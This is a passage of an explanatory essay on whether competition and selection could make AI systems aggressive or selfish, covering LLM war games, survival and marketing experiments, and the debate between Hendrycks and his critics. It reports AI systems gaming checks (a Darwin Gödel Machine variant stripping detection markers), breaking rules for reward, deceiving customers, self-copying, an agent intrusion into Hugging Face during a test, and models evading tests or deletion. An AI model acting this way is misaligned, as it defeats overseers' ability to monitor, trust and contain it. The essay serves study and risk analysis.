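These models may be imitating economists, since many textbooks explain that a rational player contributes nothing in the public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models whose cooperation collapsed were much more likely than cooperative ones to cite the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its choice alone, to justify a decision. Li and Shirado suggest another cause, which is that reasoning techniques come partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is always another's loss. Neither explanation has been tested.

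Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros got different results when they ran a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2025. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. Which company made a model seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

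### Simulated nuclear crises

In war games, language models can choose more violent actions than keeping a few points. Researchers at Stanford ran such games in 2024 with early versions of ChatGPT and Claude and with Meta's Llama-2, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Also in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

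In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own.

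In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning weapons aimed at military targets on or near the battlefield. Strategic nuclear weapons are for attacking an enemy's homeland, including its cities. The table shows how often each model reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself:

| Highest level reached, at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
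|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up about 7% of actions. After one side took a nuclear action (including threats and displays), the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

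The results provide little evidence about whether more capable models fight more. Payne did not compare stronger and weaker versions of the same model, and the oldest of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4, used tactical nuclear weapons most often.

### Deadlines and opponents

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to every other model it faced. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. In one of these, it was restrained for 18 turns, then launched several nuclear strikes while its opponent, Gemini, still predicted a conventional attack.

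A deadline can make attacking more attractive because a player that is losing has no later chance to recover. Similarly, an animal with only one chance to mate has less reason to retreat from a fight. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. One described an imminent nuclear attack by the opponent and included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, defeat meant the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders, and the instructions required the models to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

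The opponent also mattered. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear strike on a military base in one country's homeland, and when Claude played Gemini, it escalated to threats against cities. In a different scenario, two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh.

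Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people rated its answers, and that extreme pressure can overcome this restraint. He can't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the model's training. Even when GPT-5.2 attacked, it described its strikes as avoiding population centres, and it never deliberately chose full nuclear war.

### Did the game reward escalation?

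According to *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026), a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, questioned whether the simulation itself encouraged escalation. The rules in Payne's appendices support this criticism:

1. In each turn, the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and a bigger difference between the two actions brings a bigger gain.
2. A side that gains enough territory wins at once.
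3. The two most serious nuclear threats bring their full gain only if one side has already used a nuclear weapon.
4. Nuclear combat destroys part of both armies, but dead civilians do not affect the result.
5. The game counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose full nuclear war in the same turn.

Under these rules, a concession gives up territory and gains nothing, so it isn't surprising that no model made one. In hawk-dove terms, the prize is large and the losses from fighting are small. The models couldn't see the numerical values behind the options, but they could see the results of earlier turns. They were also told in their instructions that backing down would look weak and lose them their allies.

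The rules alone can't explain the models' behavior, because GPT-5.2 played by the same rules and often held back, even though this made it lose. Payne also points out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that they would all have escalated as far in a game that rewarded compromise, since every game in the tournament had the same basic rules.

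Some of the models' reasoning echoed their instructions. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tactic, but the instructions had introduced one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Payne also mentions that the models' training text includes many Cold War writings that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The models may have been imitating strategists of that period as well as responding to incentives.

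Another criticism, made in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* on the forum LessWrong, is that the study's chart counts accidents as the model's own behaviour. To imitate the confusion of war, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars happened this way, after it had chosen something less extreme. Payne explains the accidents clearly in his text, but someone who saw only the chart would think that GPT-5.2 was the model most willing to start a full nuclear war, when only Gemini chose to start one, and did so once.

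According to *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, the study is more careful than most headlines about it. Payne himself warns that 21 games are too few to be confident about every pattern. The newer *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) may help, since it tests models on arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

Choosing a nuclear strike in a war game isn't aggression in itself, just as capturing a city in a board game doesn't mean a player wants to hurt anyone. Training permanently changed the agents in Gathering into ones that drive rivals away, whereas Payne's models were the same after the games as before. His results are more useful as a warning about asking models for advice. If an official described a real crisis in similar terms and asked a model what to do, the model might recommend an attack for the same reasons, whether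 or not it had any hostile aim.

### Competing for energy and for customers

Some experiments give language models something to compete for without telling them to win. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which agents die if they run out of energy. Moving uses 2 units per turn, standing still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150. Energy sources are scattered across a grid and refill slowly, and agents can see and message others nearby. The agents, which include versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, receive information about their surroundings and possible actions but no instruction to survive.

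If agents in such a world protect themselves at the expense of others, they aren't simply obeying an order, but they could still be imitating survival stories. As with the blackmail tests, researchers could check this by keeping the same rules and removing the drama, here by replacing the words "energy" and "death" with neutral terms.

Real companies are more likely to train models to win customers than to survive on a grid. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models for success with simulated audiences in three settings: selling products, winning votes and attracting attention on social media. The models became more successful and less honest:

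| Setting | Gain | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The largest figure is a relative increase, so it could describe a small absolute change, such as disinformation rising from 1 post in 100 to about 3. Still, the changes all went in the same direction, and they appeared even though El and Zou had explicitly told the models to be truthful. The reward for pleasing an audience evidently influenced the models more than the instruction did.

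Most of this isn't aggression. A misleading advertisement may harm the customer, but the harm is usually a side effect of trying to get the customer's money. A false story meant to ruin a rival candidate would be aggression, but the figures count such attacks together with other disinformation. It is also unclear how much rivalry contributed. A company with no competitors could also sell more by exaggerating, so rewarding a model for sales might make it dishonest even if it had no rivals.

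## Could selection among AI systems produce aggression anew?

Rewarding a model for sales changes that one model, but competition can also change the whole population of AI systems, because people keep, copy and build on the systems that do well and drop the rest. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that this process is natural selection, and that it will favour systems that act against human interests even if no developer wants them. If he is right, it hardly matters that machines have no evolutionary past, because natural selection is already acting on them.

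### How competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that AI systems easily meet the conditions for natural selection. They differ because an army, a bank and a student want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code and training data and imitate successful rivals. Some systems also spread much further than others. He compares them to web browsers, where Chrome did so well that Microsoft dropped Internet Explorer and built a new browser on the same technology as Chrome.

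Much of the argument relies on a hypothetical example in which one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents may rarely break the law, but they have all the options the law-abiding agents have, plus some illegal ones, so they do better whenever breaking the law would be profitable and go unnoticed. Other companies then have to copy the second company or lose business.

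Hendrycks expects other traits to spread in the same way. An agent that has become part of a firm's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner or pressure the owner to keep it.

His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used to beat the world champion in 1997. The later program AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and language models have picked up abilities that their makers didn't plan or expect. At each step, developers gave up some understanding in exchange for better performance. AI systems have become harder to understand, but that doesn't mean they have become more selfish. Modern chatbots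 are far more obliging than Deep Blue was, even though they are far harder to understand.

By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A program that puts a clerk out of work can be selfish in this sense. His animal examples include a male lion that kills another male's cubs, a cuckoo that lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and a parasite called the lancet liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. Of these, only the lion is clearly aggressive. Natural selection could therefore spread selfish AI systems that never attack anyone.

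Geoffrey Hinton has argued that rival superintelligences would evolve and that the most aggressive of them would win. That prediction depends on the prize outweighing the harm from fighting, since aggressive animals in the hawk-dove game take over completely only under that condition. A superintelligence that attacked an equal might lose everything, and a rival that stayed out of the fight could then overtake both.

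### How fast a trait can spread

Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use grab more computing time than their tasks need, and that these grabbers are copied 10% more often per round than the other agents. The ratio of grabbers to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a tenth each round, so after *n* rounds it is

1.1ⁿ / 99

The grabbers make up half the population when this ratio reaches 1, after about 48.2 rounds, so they are in the majority by round 49.

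| Round | Grabbers' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 49% |
| 72 | 91% |

How alarming this is depends on how long a round lasts. The takeover needs half a century if a round is the yearly release of a new model, but only seven weeks if people copy and adjust agents every day.

Suppose someone tests the agents and removes a fraction *s* of the grabbers in every round. Each round then multiplies the ratio of grabbers to other agents by 1.1 × (1 − *s*), so the grabbers' share falls if *s* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Removing 15% of the grabbers per round cuts their share from 1% to about 0.04% by round 49. Removing 5% only delays their growth, and they exceed half the population in round 105.

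A screen can therefore miss most of the grabbers every time and still outweigh their 10% advantage, as long as it keeps working. Hendrycks assumes, in effect, that human choices give grabbers that advantage, while his main critics think those choices act as the screen.

### Breeders and blind selection

The critics, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, give their full argument in the *Philosophical Studies* version of *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but note that dogs do too, and people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. Dogs that bite people often die young or never breed, so selection works against aggression towards humans. They conclude that selfishness is the expected result only of blind selection, and that under controlled breeding the result depends on what the breeders want.

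Their test for controlled breeding is whether humans control reproduction. House cats meet it only partly, because most choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet it for now. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, rather than because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild, and those people could have decided otherwise.

Boudry and Friederich also borrow an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. They argue that AI evolution is less Darwinian than animal evolution because developers can take ideas from any company and redesign a system from scratch, whereas a typical animal inherits only from its parents and differs from them slightly. This argument does little to answer Hendrycks's concerns, because bacteria also take genes from unrelated lineages and become resistant to antibiotics faster as a result.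 Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a worrying equivalent, in which a language model works out what it needs in order to copy itself and then finds code that does it.

Who selects, and for what, matters more. Boudry and Friederich caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army may breed AI systems to kill. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined an extreme case in which an army walls off ten thousand square miles of jungle and lets millions of robots battle for control of a factory inside. The factory builds only robots like the winners. The army would set up the contest to breed the ultimate soldier, but no one would choose the individual winners.

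Commercial competition is a harder case because companies might breed aggressive machines by accident. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines, for example, advertise their safety and suffer badly when it fails. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed poor security and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation.

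The comparison with airlines works best for harm that falls on the customer. Passengers avoid an unsafe airline because they would be on the plane if it crashed, but a company whose agent sabotages a competitor may be pleased with the agent, at least until someone finds out. Customers can't always protect themselves either. When El and Zou trained models to win over simulated buyers, the models became more deceptive. Markets select against harm that buyers both notice and suffer, so harm that is hidden from buyers or falls on other people can persist.

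### Many breeders at once

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises by itself in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw the same distinction. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that both sides also think the debate pays too much attention to whether AI reaches human-level intelligence. They disagree about how much longer people will control the selection of AI systems.

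Müller and colleagues object first that there is often no central breeder. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can copy and modify the models. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may later select for holding users' attention, and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. The blogger bturtel argues in *Darwin’s LLMs* that selection occurs on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, because the most popular models have millions of downloads and the least popular have none.

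Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and dog breeds through their own choices, with no central plan and often without thinking of it as breeding. He adds that people with different tastes will pull AI systems in different directions, which makes it less likely that all systems end up selfish. If some systems do harm, he would blame human intentions, as with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

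He is right that a criminal who picks the best hacking agent is not selecting blindly. But the more breeders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will breed for attack. If breeders want different things, not every system will become aggressive, but some still can. Differences among breeders also weaken the screen in the example above. If one platform doesn't test its agents, the grabbers there still reach a majority by round 49, and users can then copy them to platforms that do test.

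### Breeding for intelligence

The second objection is that AI developers select systems for intelligence, whereas farmers selected animals and plants for fur colour, milk taste or stalk size, none of which makes an organism harder to control. Müller and colleagues think selecting for intelligence closes the gap in ability that lets humans stay in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that such selection will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

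Boudry disagrees that this is more likely, citing chess programs that became far stronger without becoming harder to control. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Selecting for ability alone gives a system no reason to escape, but if it already has one, for instance because shutdown would interrupt its task, greater ability makes the escape more likely to succeed.

Domestic animals aren't a clean example for Müller and colleagues either, because breeders did select for at least one trait that affects control, tameness. A sheepdog is clever enough to outmanoeuvre a flock and still comes when the shepherd whistles, because shepherds wanted both intelligence and obedience. AI companies can likewise select for both, but intelligence is easier to measure. A company can check whether a program fixed a bug, but nobody can test in advance whether it will obey under every future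 condition.

### Passing the test

In July 2026 the journal published a short commentary by Boudry and a reply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare, catastrophic failures.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want*, concedes the point but sees nothing new in it. For thousands of years, breeders knew nothing about genes and kept the dogs they liked. Darwin made the same observation in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." The method sometimes failed, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. But a machine, unlike a potato, can be harmless while it is being tested and harmful afterwards. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which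 installed software that made its engines run more cleanly during an official emissions test than on the road, so the government was rewarding cars for passing the test when it thought it was rewarding them for being clean.

Boudry and Friederich think that an AI system that hides its selfishness from testers must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This argument depends on deception always needing a motive. Volkswagen's engineers meant to cheat on emissions tests, but evolution can produce the same effect without a motive.

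*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the inputs used in the test, so they passed it and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

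Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones. The programs then evolved to use their speed-enhancing abilities only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test. He finally stopped copying speeds from increasing by tracking them along each line of descent in the main environment.

These programs had no goals and did not know anyone was testing them. Mutation produced some that happened to pass, and the screen deleted the others. The anecdote therefore supports Müller and colleagues on the danger of imperfect tests, though Ofria eventually solved the problem by watching what the programs did outside the test.

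Something similar may have happened to people. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whom Hendrycks cites, notes that societies have punished bullies and cheats for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because many such people behave well when they are likely to get caught. If Wrangham is right about self-domestication, punishment removed much of people's reactive aggression, which is easy to see, but left their ability to plan an attack. A screen that catches AI systems when they make open threats might likewise remove the visible aggression and leave the ability to plan.

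Boudry thinks such comparisons fail for language models. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more young if the trick works, but in his view, misleading a user has no effect on how many copies of a chatbot there will be. This is too strong, because if a company tests ten versions of a model and releases the one that seems safest, a version that conceals its faults has a better chance of release, and the company may build its next model on that one. Boudry's better point is that nobody has shown deceptive models displacing honest ones over many generations. Companies also usually retrain a model when they catch it misbehaving, which works against deception, or at least the kind they catch.

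The grabber example shows how much a good disguise helps. Suppose a strict screen removes half of the ordinary grabbers in each round, but one grabber in a hundred passes it every time. The ordinary grabbers soon disappear. The disguised ones start as one agent in 10,000 and keep their 10% advantage, so they reach a majority in round 97 instead of round 49. Making the screen stricter wouldn't delay them further, because they would still pass it, so only a different kind of test would help.

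### After an escape

A domestic animal is feral if it has escaped and breeds on its own. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich apply the word to AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous. Domesticated animals and plants regularly go feral, and *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such cases, shows that domestication "is not always a one-way process".

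Feral AI systems would at least start out tame. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. But feral AI systems would stay docile only if docility did not reduce the number of copies they left.

People would presumably try to delete the escaped systems, and here Müller and colleagues warn that any containment short of perfect selects for whatever can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that one escaped program in 10,000 can evade deletion, and that the programs are otherwise alike. The time until evaders make up half of the survivors depends on how thorough the deletion is:

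| Ordinary programs deleted per round | Rounds until half the survivors are evaders |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 90% | 4 |

The most thorough deletion breeds resistance the fastest, as Müller and colleagues would expect. But the table gives shares, and people would care more about how many programs are left. If a million programs double in every round and people then delete 90% of the ordinary ones, about 3,200 programs remain after four rounds, compared with 16 million without any deletion. The 1,600 evaders among them would need about ten more rounds to grow back to a million, and in that time people could look for a way to delete them too. Doctors reason similarly when they treat an infection with several drugs at once, since a microbe that resists one drug seldom resists them all.

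Boudry expects an arms race of this kind, with no final winner, in which obedient AI systems will have to hunt down feral ones. Computer viruses, some of which rewrite their own code to escape detection, have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without causing a real catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey.

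Parasites have reason to spare their hosts because they can't live without them. This would protect people from feral AI only while the AI depended on them, for example to run power stations and make computer chips. Boudry mentions that humans are an exception to his rule, since they drove many large animals to extinction. He adds that those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. That may be enough to protect people, provided the domesticated systems are at least as capable as the feral ones and stay domesticated.

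### How close is blind selection?

Müller and colleagues asked in their original paper whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry found the comparison overblown because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have always been under human control. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues said they had meant that people knew how new diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

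The reply also cites reports that AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't yet a result of evolution. For evolution to occur, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on, and keep copying themselves for many rounds before anyone deleted them.

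The same applies to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. One of Boudry's readers called this clear evidence that the line between domesticated and feral AI is collapsing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. The incident gives good reason to doubt that a sealed test environment will stay sealed. But the agents attacked as a means to another goal, and their behaviour had not been shaped by earlier generations of escaped agents.

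Some researchers now use evolution deliberately. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a new version and tests that version on coding problems. Promising versions join the archive and can be modified in turn. Since the programs also get better at modifying programs, Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem.

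Boudry disagrees, because people chose the two sets of coding problems that determine success. He is right that people set the criteria, but they don't always get what they intended. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the programs for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One descendant scored well by removing the markers that the researchers' check used to detect these claims.

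Agents that keep learning while in use raise a similar problem. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) tested language models that continued to adapt to their own experience after safety training. Models that at first followed the rules began to break them when doing so kept bringing a higher reward. In groups, agents copied one another's successful violations. The researchers had set up the rewards, so this wasn't blind selection, and breaking a rule doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. Still, it is evidence that good behaviour learned in training can wear off when other behaviour brings a higher reward.

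Boudry and Friederich argue that even if AI systems took over their own development, selection still wouldn't be blind, because the systems would plan their successors intelligently. That is true, but breeding was reassuring only because humans did it, and a machine that designed its own successors would select for whatever it happened to value.

Neither side can say when any of this might happen. Müller and colleagues therefore invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm precaution can do, as when fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more coal. The two sides are closer in practice, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further and want complete, centralised human control over how AI systems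 reproduce. That would be hard to combine with open models, since anyone can copy them.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to make the question less dependent on intuition. They would examine each system for five properties:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances of itself;
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
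- whether it has ways of changing them;
- whether something, such as a reward, sales or the evasion of controls, makes some versions more successful than others;
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or a robot.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has the middle three. By this measure, it differs from an ecosystem mainly because it can't copy itself freely and has nowhere to spread.

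### Parasites, partners and attackers

If blind selection did begin, the best clue to its results would come from artificial worlds where it has already happened. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a computer world where short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The first program had 80 instructions. Much shorter programs soon evolved that had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Ray called them parasites. Some hosts evolved resistance to them, and others, which he called hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves.

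Tierra is good evidence that selection among programs produces exploitation without anyone designing it, but weaker evidence about aggression. Ray's rules let a program read and run its neighbours' instructions but not overwrite them, so programs evolved to use their neighbours' code and had no direct way to destroy a rival. DeepMind's agents in Gathering did have a beam that removed rivals, and they learned to use it when apples were scarce.

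Cooperation could evolve as well, but Hendrycks doubts that it would include people. Animals help others who are likely to return the favour, and humans might have little to offer a much more capable machine. He points out that people cooperate with each other all the time but hardly ever with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. Selection favours such help when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper loses. Two identical copies of a program are fully related, so selection would favour a copy that let people delete it to save two others, but people have no such kinship with AI systems.

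Close cooperation among copies could make an attack on outsiders more likely, as it does for Choi and Bowles's simulated fighters and for chimpanzees on patrol. Hendrycks makes this comparison, and he doubts that intelligent machines would become kind by reasoning about morality. Such reasoning would protect people only if it could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and the machines acted on them. Under selection, acting on them must also not reduce the number of copies a system leaves.

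For now, usefulness is probably the most successful strategy. People own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide what to install, so an AI system spreads mainly by pleasing them. Wheat covers a large part of the world's farmland for much the same reason. A system that attacked its users would lose its best way to reproduce. Parasitism comes next, because wasting a little of the user's money or attention, roughly as people complain software already does, is much safer than an open attack.

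Aggression becomes a good strategy when a system can take resources by force and has little to lose. Programs may meet the second condition more easily than animals because they can be restored from copies. A program with a thousand copies loses only a thousandth of itself when someone deletes one. In the hawk-dove model, a loss that small means even a small prize can make fighting worthwhile. Criminals have already written programs that secretly use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency and shut down any rival programs on them. People designed these attacks, but blind selection could favour the same behaviour, because a program that removes its rivals gets the whole processor.

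People can make an attack much riskier for the attacker, though. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of the ancestry of each system's instructions, memories and tools, and to be able to revoke any variant. If one attack led people to delete every related copy, each attack would endanger the program's whole lineage. Selection would then favour programs that left other programs alone, but also programs that could attack without being traced.
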